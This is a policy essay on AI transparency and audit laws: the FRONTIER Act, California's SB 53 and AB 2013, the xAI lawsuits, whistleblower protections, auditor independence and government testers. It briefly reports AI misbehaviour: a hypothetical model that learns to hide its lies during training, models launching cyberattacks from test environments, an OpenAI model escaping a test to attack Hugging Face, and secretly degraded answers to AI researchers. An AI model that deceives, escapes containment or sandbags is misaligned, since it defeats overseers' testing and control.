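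State attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and could sue companies that break the disclosure rules, which would partly check a captured federal regulator. But if the US attorney general sues first, states can't sue over the same violations while that case lasts, and if a state sues first, a later federal case puts the state's case on hold. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could therefore bring a weak case and settle it for a small sum.

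The two tests therefore favor opposite answers, but not equally strongly. Having one rulebook for disclosure would save little, because the rule applies mainly to companies with billions to spend, while losing independent state regulators could do serious harm. The case for uniformity is stronger for state laws that regulate the use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies that merely used AI in hiring or lending, and they counted at least a dozen states with similar proposals. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to pass laws like that, while displacing the state laws that burden small companies least.

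### After the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. The House sent it to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

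Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new members to want heavier regulation, but points out that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this will produce a modest law. Preemption is an obvious subject for a bargain, because the White House wants it and Trahan has already faced strong opposition to it from groups that support AI safety rules. An expiration date for preemption, as in the June draft, would be a fairly easy concession for either side.

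## How a duty to disclose can be abused

Officials who can't block a release can still abuse a disclosure rule, because it gives them information about a company and sometimes a legal basis for demanding more. A hostile official could use such a demand to influence a chatbot's answers, or study a confidential report to decide which company to pressure. Disclosure could also reveal a company's methods to its rivals. And if officials classify what they learn, only the executive branch will see it, even if legislators wrote the rule to inform the public.

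### A ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbot responses to a request to rank the last five presidents "specifically regarding antisemitism". According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI ranked Donald Trump last despite his pro-Israel policies. The announcement doesn't include a ranking from Microsoft's Copilot, although Bailey wrote to Microsoft too.

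Bailey relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a consumer law that lets the attorney general investigate deceptive business practices. He argued that the companies advertise their chatbots as neutral, so a slanted answer deceives customers. He asked whether they coach their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently, and demanded all internal records on how they select, curate or censor inputs. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that part of his demand could cover almost every document about training a language model.

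Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that a state can't use the threat of a consumer investigation to change how a company's products talk about the president. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the National Rifle Association, which had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its politics. But Evelyn Douek of Stanford thought that officials who send letters demanding documents often aren't trying to win in court. The documents might include emails in which employees mock conservatives, and an official can publish those to shame a company into changing its policies, so many companies would rather appease the official than take that risk.

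OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or did not respond to Platformer. It is not clear whether any of the four companies handed over records or changed a model.

Bailey did all this without an AI transparency law, so the case doesn't show that such laws cause this kind of abuse. A law that required companies to disclose a short list of documents would have given him much less than he asked for. But the case does expose a weakness in one of Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures, the compulsory model specification. Bailey needed a public claim of neutrality to compare with the chatbots' answers, and a specification would contain dozens of such claims. If a company must publish that its model tries to treat politicians of all parties fairly, an official can call any answer he dislikes evidence that the company lied. California's SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because its ban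 on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's own safety framework.

The federal government can also ask for similar documents as a customer. Also in July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and show "ideological neutrality", and allowed vendors to meet part of the requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specification or evaluations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the June 2026 order on frontier models doesn't mention this policy. A government can reasonably want to know how a product it pays for behaves, and these documents are far narrower than Bailey's "all documents". But officials decide whether a model is neutral enough, and a company that sells the same model to all its customers may change it for all of them to keep a federal contract.

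### What California asked of X

California had already tried to make social media companies report on political speech through a 2022 law, AB 587. Companies with at least $100 million in revenue had to tell the attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to count the posts they had flagged and removed in each category. A company that left something out could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. The law didn't require companies to remove any posts or even to have a policy, and the state defended it as "only a transparency measure".

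X, formerly Twitter, sued and lost in the trial court, but won on appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith held that the reports would make companies give their opinions on fiercely disputed questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. He wrote that a state could not require the answers just because customers might find them useful, since by that reasoning it could also make a company publish its managers' political affiliations.

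The judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, under which a state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no milder law would do. California didn't argue that AB 587 could pass this test. The court mentioned that a milder law could require a company to disclose whether it moderates a category without having to define it, or to publish a sample of the posts it removed without having to explain why. It didn't promise that either requirement would be legal.

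California settled the case in February 2025, agreeing that these provisions violate the First Amendment and paying X $345,576 in costs. Companies must still publish their terms of service and describe how they enforce them.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who has opposed these laws for years and calls them "mandatory editorial transparency", thinks that even the surviving parts are unconstitutional. He objects that to prove a company described its moderation inadequately, the state has to investigate how the company decides what to publish, which the First Amendment is supposed to prevent. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, he also predicted that most companies would respond with vague generalities. He wrote that if he were in charge of compliance, he would avoid detail so as not to breach his own terms by accident.

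A state can also influence companies without suing them. Companies that must report removals by category know which numbers officials will look at. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the argument that companies will make special decisions in those categories "to please the regulators and enforcers who are watching them". The Ninth Circuit judges took this pressure into account but said their ruling did not depend on the motives of California's officials. A disclosure law can therefore be unconstitutional even if everyone who wrote it was sincere.

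### Facts, predictions and opinions

Most disclosures the new AI laws require are about the company's own product, whereas those under AB 587 were about other people's posts. The main test of whether courts will treat the new laws differently is xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, a California law that has required developers since January 2026 to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary to cover, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted material and when the developer collected it.

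Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that there is "nothing political" about a customer wanting to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. He saw nothing in the law to suggest that California wanted to change the output of xAI's models. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, so the law faced an easier test than strict scrutiny, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

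The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backs the state, thought xAI would probably lose but compared the case to an unlikely but very damaging catastrophe.

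A climate disclosure ruling issued nine days before the hearing may matter more for AI safety reports than the training-data case. California had passed two laws requiring large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. The Ninth Circuit let the state collect figures on companies' own emissions and on the energy they buy. It blocked the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions, and it kept the risk reports on hold. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court reasoned that the risk reports would force companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to make value judgments on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and the state can still try to prove its case at trial.

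A developer that reports its model's score on a biology test is much like a factory that reports its emissions. A safety case is more like the climate risk report, because the developer has to predict what people will do with the model and judge how much risk is acceptable. A court might still distinguish the two, since a safety case is about a product people can buy and the climate reports were about the company's finances. But SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments as well as facts, and those summaries now look more vulnerable. A cautious legislator would require companies to report what they tested, what they found and what they did about it, but not why they think the result is good enough. That would leave out most of Ball and Kokotajlo's third measure.

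The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends free speech against governments, supports California on the training-data law. The Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its brief, which argues that a few large companies control what anyone can learn about these systems, and that courts should review leniently laws that give users accurate information about commercial products, provided they don't unduly burden the company's own speech. The Institute would allow a duty to list data sources, but not necessarily AB 587's questions about hate speech. Some of Goldman's worry remains, because someone still has to decide whether a list is complete. But an official has much less room for abuse in a dispute over whether a company left out a dataset than in one over whether it has the right definition of extremism.

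### What an official can do with a confidential report

Legislators who fear losing in court have a reason to require reports to the government instead of to the public. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their prices to a state agency. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that, under that decision, a duty to tell the public something generally faces strict scrutiny unless the information counts as commercial speech, while a duty to report to the government faces an easier test. Oregon's agency publishes the drug reports, including trade secrets when it thinks publication is in the public interest. The industry group PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

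This incentive is unfortunate for the abuse test, because an official who is the only person outside the company to have read a report can act on it without the public knowing why. Suppose a developer's quarterly summary on internal use reveals that an unreleased model now does most of the company's research. The official could demand early access for a friendly agency, warn a favoured competitor, or argue for merging the leading companies into a national programme. The company would know why, but might be afraid to say so. If the report were public, the official could still do all these things, but journalists, legislators and judges could compare the official's stated reasons with the report.

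This danger is mostly hypothetical. When Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, he was reacting to a contract dispute and didn't need a safety report to single out the company. But if an official did misuse a confidential report, outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

California's attorney general can enforce a disclosure law against a company while investigating it for something else. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the attorney general, Rob Bonta, would probably enforce it at his discretion through the state's Unfair Competition Law. While Bonta was defending the law against xAI, his office was also investigating the company over sexual images of people who had not consented to them (The American Bazaar, 2026). The investigation had an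 obvious purpose, and there is no sign that he used either matter to gain an advantage in the other. A less scrupulous attorney general could offer to overlook an inadequate data summary if the company made a concession on another matter.

### What competitors can learn

xAI's other main complaint is that AB 2013 destroys its trade secrets. It says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. Bernal thought this too abstract, because xAI never claimed that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. The company had also published a summary the day after it sued, and said that this summary revealed no secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs without suing.

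How much a disclosure gives away depends on its detail. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) imagines a developer with a new way of filtering data, which can say that it filters its data without revealing how. The risk that AB 2013 will expose trade secrets therefore seems small, but the law, unlike SB 53, has no exception for them. It also has no size threshold, so it covers a small developer that substantially modifies someone else's open-weight model and gives the result away. On the concentration test, the missing threshold is a worse defect than the leak xAI fears. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, nevertheless supports the law and argues that basic facts about training data can help reveal how concentrated the market is.

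Companies can also use each other's disclosures to compete less. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete suppliers charged, hoping to encourage competition, and average prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year. Once each supplier could see its rivals' discounts, none gained much by offering one. Safety disclosures don't contain prices, so AI companies are unlikely to repeat this exactly, but they could read each other's safety frameworks and all settle on the weakest promise anyone has made. Requiring companies to publish what they have already done, rather than their plans for future releases, would make such coordination harder.

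### How public information becomes secret

Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They can classify the results of the government's own tests, but they can't classify a developer's test results just because they find them alarming. The more developers rely on government tests, such as the classified hacking benchmark of 2026, the less they may be free to publish about their models' most dangerous abilities.

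State law can't do much about this, because SB 53 lets developers leave out whatever federal law forbids them to reveal. Some companies would probably be glad to have a reason not to publish. A disclosure law could require developers to run their own tests and publish the results whether or not the government has tested the same model. This would duplicate some work, and officials would sometimes have good reason to object, for instance if a result showed attackers which kind of software to target. The law could allow a delay with a fixed end date in such cases.

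### Drafting against abuse, and the price for honest investigators

Bailey could demand nearly everything because a consumer-protection law must cover every kind of fraud, and so cannot list the documents an investigator may need. A law that covers only a handful of AI developers can include such a list, which would prevent officials from inventing their own demands. But a list fixed in the statute goes out of date. An honest investigator who learns of a new danger the year after the law passes will have no right to ask about it until the legislature acts. The law could let officials add items, provided that each addition goes through public comment and applies to every covered company, so that they can't single one out.

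Follow-up demands are harder to limit, because investigators seldom find proof in the first document they read. An investigator who doubts a company's summary of a test will want the full record. The law could limit follow-ups to a specific suspected violation and let a judge settle any dispute before the company has to comply. This would have stopped a request like Bailey's, but it would also slow down a good investigator. If the company releases a new model every three months, a judge who takes six weeks to rule would delay the investigator for almost half the time that a model is the company's newest.

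Keeping viewpoints out of the list prevents a repeat of AB 587. But it also makes it harder for an investigator to look into a company that has secretly trained its chatbot to favour its owner's preferred candidate, which would be a serious abuse of private power. A law could instead require companies to publish the instructions they actually give their models, in the companies' own words and without categories chosen by the state. Even that might fail in court, since those instructions often contain political opinions. However, anyone can ask a chatbot thousands of political questions and compare the answers without any legal powers.

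Publishing everything is the best protection against an official who wants to act on private knowledge. But companies write public documents with their critics and competitors in mind, and an investigator might learn more from a frank confidential report. Legislators could let some reports stay confidential for a year before they are published, except for details that would still help an attacker. An official who misused a report would then expect outsiders to read it eventually.

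Before a report is published, the law can forbid officials to use it for anything except safety. But this would stop an honest investigator from acting on evidence of other wrongdoing, such as fraud against investors, which another agency would have to discover independently. An exception for serious crimes would help, though a determined official could probably find a crime to investigate. The ban also wouldn't cover reports that are already public, and it would be hard to enforce even for confidential ones because officials can't forget what they have read. Congress can also remove such a ban, as it did for census records during the Second World War. The Census Bureau then gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

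## Who checks that the disclosures are true

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the attorney general first has to discover that the statement is false, and the law assigns nobody to inspect the company. The information has to come from employees, outside auditors, or bodies that test models for the government or the industry.

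### The bet on indispensable employees

Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal relied mostly on employees to expose false disclosures. When Nathan Labenz interviewed them about it, he objected that a law protecting whistleblowers gives a reckless company a reason to get rid of likely whistleblowers early. He thought something like this had already been happening, whether or not those people had left by choice.

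Ball admitted that this was a hard problem and offered what he called a bet. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he guessed that only about 250 people really matter to frontier AI. He expected many of them to have high integrity and the companies to feel unable to do without them. A company can easily replace an average engineer who asks awkward questions, but perhaps not the person who designed its training method. Kokotajlo also supported protecting whistleblowers but said it was "definitely not a total solution", because a company could fire the people who would speak up, push them out or exclude them from important decisions.

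Exclusion may be the easiest of these to do without anyone noticing. Labenz had heard that employees now learned about some research projects only when the projects were nearly ready to launch. To see why this matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that each person who knows about a hidden danger has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, and that a company can cut each remaining person's chance to 0.2% by removing the people most likely to talk.

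| Chance that at least one person reports | 250 people know | 10 people know |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 2% chance of reporting | 99% | 18% |
| Each has a 0.2% chance of reporting | 39% | 2% |

In practice, colleagues influence each other's decisions to report. Seeing someone report safely may encourage others, and a dismissal may silence a whole team. Still, Ball's bet looks good only if many people inside the company know the secret, and a company can limit who knows it for legitimate security reasons.

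Both men wanted employees to report privately to the government rather than to the press, since an employee often can't prove a claim without revealing the company's intellectual property. Kokotajlo particularly liked the idea of an anonymous hotline, and he gave an example of a problem it should handle. A company finds that its latest model is sometimes dishonest, although its training was supposed to prevent this. The model already does most of the company's research, so stopping would mean falling behind. Someone suggests punishing the model for each lie they have found and carrying on once they find no more. This might make the model honest or just better at hiding its lies.

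An employee who reported this might not be accusing anyone of breaking a law or publishing a falsehood. The official who answered the hotline would need to understand the training method well enough to tell a minor flaw from a serious danger. Few attorneys general employ anyone who could do that, so whistleblowing works much better if the government also has technical experts.

Kokotajlo also had a simpler use in mind, which was to hold companies to their own promises. He said that GPT-4 had been released in India in violation of a safety board's procedure, and that nobody was told. That release hurt no one, but he wanted outsiders to hear about such breaches before the models became dangerous. Ball was more forgiving about changes of plan, because so much changes at these companies in a year, but he thought they should at least explain why they departed from a published plan.

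### Whistleblower law in practice

SB 53 makes it easier for a covered employee to win in court. If the employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their being punished, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can also make the developer pay a successful employee's legal fees. But these rules help only staff who work on safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributed this narrowing to late amendments.

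There is no comparable federal law for AI employees yet. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Obernolte and Trahan's June House draft, had a section against retaliation.

The clearest public case so far concerns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Devin Kim, one of its first employees in 2024, rose to a senior position within months. He sued in June 2026, alleging that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, had rejected safety measures and then fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to brief company leaders on AI safety. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim said that Elon Musk, who runs the company, had expected proper safety testing. xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

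SB 53 wasn't in force when Kim lost his job. In his complaint, Kim argues that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law. He presumably makes this argument because California's general whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts. If his account is accurate, it counts against Ball's bet, since xAI was willing to lose an early, senior employee. Kim did eventually speak out, and he now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. But he sued nine months after his dismissal, and a developer can release several models in that time.

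Corporate fraud offers a larger sample. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees exposed 17% of them. Of the named employees, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost much of their responsibility. Congress outlawed such retaliation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of decisions under the Act and found that employees won only 3.6% of cases at the initial stage. Some of the losing claims were surely weak, but such a low success rate could still discourage employees from speaking up.

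Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can collect a share of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in the study, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no reward, and one would be hard to design for AI safety because the most useful report comes before any harm, when there may be no money to recover. The law could give employees a share of the fine for a false disclosure, but even the maximum fine of $1 million is less than many senior researchers would lose by leaving.

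### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

Auditors can look for false statements without risking their careers. The FRONTIER Act would require two different outside checks, the second only for the very largest developers.

| | Annual compliance audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Do its framework, management, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
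| Who may do it | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience with experts on frontier safety | An independent verification organisation (IVO) with a federal licence |
| Who hires it | The developer | The developer |
| Rules on conflicts of interest | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Reports on funding and income, self-audits of staff and leaders, and proof of independence from the AI industry |

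A compliance audit complements a transparency rule. If a company has promised to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the auditor can ask for the test records. A company with weak promises can pass easily, but the public at least learns whether it kept them. The auditor needs good records, though, because it is hard to reconstruct in December what the staff knew in March. Germer (2026) warned in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late unless companies keep records as events happen.

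An IVO must decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, which is a much harder question. According to the bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Two honest IVOs could examine the same model and disagree about whether faster medical research justifies a 1-in-10,000 chance of an engineered pandemic. More testing might narrow the estimate of the risk, but it would not determine how much risk the public should bear.

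To get a licence, an IVO must give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan that covers its tests and measurements, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep up with the technology. The plan must also explain how the IVO will prescribe corrections when it finds a problem. The Under Secretary grants the licence only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the industry. Expert panels can advise on licences.

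The IVO would see unredacted documents, according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). When it found a weakness, it would prescribe a correction and report to the Under Secretary. State attorneys general who had opted in could also receive reports and referrals. Regulations would set out when a correction becomes compulsory. But only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, and only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, so most adverse findings would lead to corrections and disputes rather than a suspension.

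The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turned out to have been too risky, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would discourage an IVO from pleasing its client. It would also encourage the IVO to list every weakness it can think of, since adding a recommendation takes little effort and might save its licence later. A developer that receives a long list may struggle to tell which few recommendations matter.

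The licence also gives officials some indirect power over developers. The Under Secretary must revoke it if an IVO's methods have become obsolete, and almost any testing method in AI is out of date within a year. An official who dislikes a developer could hint to its IVO that the IVO's tests look outdated, and the IVO may then become stricter with that developer without any order that a court could review. This kind of pressure would be harder to apply if the standards for obsolescence were published and IVOs had time to update their methods before losing the licence.

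### Audit laws in the states

Illinois has gone furthest of the states. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to have independent audits every year and sets rules on auditors' access, how long companies keep the results and what they publish. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two other approaches. In California, SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing, which could lead to a bill early in 2027. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group whose staff advised on the Illinois wording and testified for the California bills.

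California's register could help companies avoid incompetent auditors. But if the state defines an audit broadly, a university group might need to register before it tests a chatbot and publishes the results, and officials could then hinder a critic of a company or the state. A narrow definition that covers only the audits required by law would avoid this. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause may override all three states' efforts on frontier developers, because it covers the choice of auditor.

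### Auditors between the companies and the state

Leicht argues that outside evaluators guard against the concentration of power in government as well as in companies. Good private evaluators would weaken the security agencies' claim to be the only experts. A small civilian agency could rely on the evaluators' tests instead of accepting the judgment of a large intelligence agency. Leicht also thinks a market of evaluators could grow faster than any government department. He says evaluators already have more expertise than anyone else outside the developers.

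Ball reached a similar conclusion from the dispute over Fable 5. *Leviathan Waking*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses a distinction from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of regulation. She argues that the public should decide what is fair and how much risk to accept, while competing private bodies, supervised by the government, work out how to meet those goals.

Ball gave an example of each kind of question. Anthropic at first set Fable 5 to secretly give worse answers to people doing frontier AI research, but quickly dropped the policy after complaints. Ball thought politicians could judge whether this was fair without running any tests. Judging how dangerous a jailbreak is takes technical skill, and he thought officials had tried to do it in a hurry, with little expertise and a prejudice against the company.

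An outside evaluator might have produced a better estimate, but no law would have required Commerce Secretary Lutnick to wait for it or follow it. Evaluators can restrain officials only if a law gives their findings legal weight, for example by requiring an independent assessment before an order can last more than a few days. The FRONTIER Act also seems to let IVOs decide how much catastrophic risk is worth accepting, a question Hadfield would leave to the public.

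In an earlier essay, "Before Leviathan Wakes", Ball suggested quasi-governmental organisations for dealing with catastrophic risk. A reader commenting on the essay at Hyperdimensional compared them to federal laboratories or science boards and wanted close monitoring of staff who move between them and the industry. The reader thought the organisations might give early warning of danger but doubted that politicians would act on it before a disaster.

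METR's 2026 review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents found gaps, which is good evidence that outsiders with access can notice problems a company has missed. OpenAI has since endorsed the FRONTIER Act's compulsory reviews, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September. Ball now works for OpenAI, but he was already recommending private evaluators, including METR, in the 2024 interview.

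### What happens when the client pays

The main danger is that an auditor will go easy on the company that pays it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests run by the companies or by vendors they choose. The FRONTIER Act would screen independent verification organizations but still let each developer pick one.

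Financial auditing has long worked this way. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and the scandal destroyed both companies. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so the firm could have lost Enron as a client without much financial damage, but the partners who dealt with Enron had far more to lose.

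AI auditors could depend much more on each client. If three IVOs split six very large developers equally, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income, and everyone in the industry would know why the client left. An IVO with ten ordinary customers and one frontier developer may be no safer if the developer pays more than the other ten combined. Developers can also depend on their auditors, since a company with only three IVOs to choose from can't easily dismiss one, especially if the others have no spare staff. That would protect a strict auditor but also let it charge high prices.

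J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis studied local offices of what were then the five biggest accounting firms and found that they reported more cautiously on larger clients rather than favouring them, apparently because a scandal involving a large client would do more damage. This is encouraging for AI, where a catastrophe after a favourable report would ruin an auditor. But a financial auditor's mistakes often come to light within a few years, when the company runs out of money. An AI auditor could approve a dangerous model and look competent for years because nobody happened to misuse it.

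Congress responded to Enron by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the lead partners on an audit to change every five years. In 2024 the board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, and in 20% of those by the four largest firms. Inspectors target riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. People who had moved from the board to KPMG also helped the firm find out in advance which of its audits the inspectors would choose, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An IVO that hires from the Under Secretary's office could gain the same advantage.

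The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 plants. For some of the plants, auditors were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and subject to surprise checks on their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the checks mattered most.

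Legislators could copy this for AI. Developers would pay fees into a common fund, and someone else would choose each developer's auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators in a broadly similar way. The difficulty for the abuse test is deciding who assigns the auditors. An official with that job could send the harshest auditor to a disfavoured company, while a random draw from a published list would leave little room for favouritism. With only three or four qualified organisations, however, excluding those with conflicts of interest may often leave hardly any to draw from.

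Ball's own scheme, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would make the certificate more valuable to the company. Developers would choose whether to join, and those certified by a private body, which the government authorises and oversees, would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This gives companies a strong reason to accept outside scrutiny voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, because the certificate might save them billions of dollars. The victims of a bad certification decision would lose their right to sue. The scheme would depend on the government noticing and removing careless certifiers before a disaster.

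Working auditors are asking for rules too. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so strict accreditation could bring it customers and keep out new competitors. The concern is still valid, since a company that only wants a certificate will choose the cheapest auditor willing to sign. A sensible accreditation scheme would test whether applicants can find faults planted in a model, which a small research group might do better than an established firm.

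### Government testers

Government testers don't rely on the companies they test for business, and they can combine a company's results with secret information about spies and hackers. The American and British institutes both depend largely on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models, but their political positions differ.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports. Kessler pointed to CAISI when legislators asked who had analysed the risk from Fable 5. A developer that gives CAISI early access therefore has to consider that the results could support an order against it. CAISI's position has also been insecure, but the June draft would establish the centre in law, according to a summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A statute would make it harder for a future administration to close the centre, but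 might not protect its director from pressure.

The UK's AI Security Institute also belongs to a government department, but it can't block a release or order a company to hand over a model. Britain is much less able than the United States to punish an American developer, so the developer has less to fear from showing the institute a fault. The developer also has less reason to cooperate, and the institute could lose access if its reports became embarrassing. Some of the institute's findings are public, such as its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

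Testing can itself be dangerous. Leicht reports that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the British institute's test environments, and that an internal OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Every organisation that tests the most dangerous models needs excellent security, which favours having a few large testers, even though a wider choice of testers would make each less powerful.

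The British arrangement looks harder for officials to abuse because the testers are further from anyone who can punish a company. The United States could create some of that distance by forbidding Commerce to use CAISI's results for export controls, except where they show an immediate danger. But then officials might have to ignore good evidence or rely on worse evidence from elsewhere. A milder safeguard would be to publish the results after a fixed delay so that outsiders could see whether the tests supported what officials did.

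### The White House and self-regulation

The Trump administration has been moving toward having the AI industry supervise itself. According to Leicht, the White House has been interested in a self-regulatory organisation, partly because some officials would rather not deal with every new AI risk themselves. Such an organisation writes rules for its industry and disciplines its members, usually under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers.

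In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers independent audits, internal controls and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. A company that breaks this moral commitment faces no fine or expulsion, whereas a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA can impose both.

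In early December, a White House task force met the companies and set a deadline for hiring an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline is December 31, and control standards and board reviews are scheduled for January, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they settle the standards the auditors will use. A company could easily pick an auditor whose methods suit it and then agree to standards that suit the auditor.

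These six companies know enough to write good standards quickly, and they can revise them without waiting for Congress. But they would also benefit from standards that fit their existing practices and are expensive for newcomers to meet. Self-policing failed on the Nasdaq stock market in the 1990s. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers almost never quoted certain prices for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they studied, which kept the dealers' profits high. The dealers' own association was supposed to police them. In 1996 the federal securities regulator censured the association for failing to do so and found that dealers had too much influence over it.

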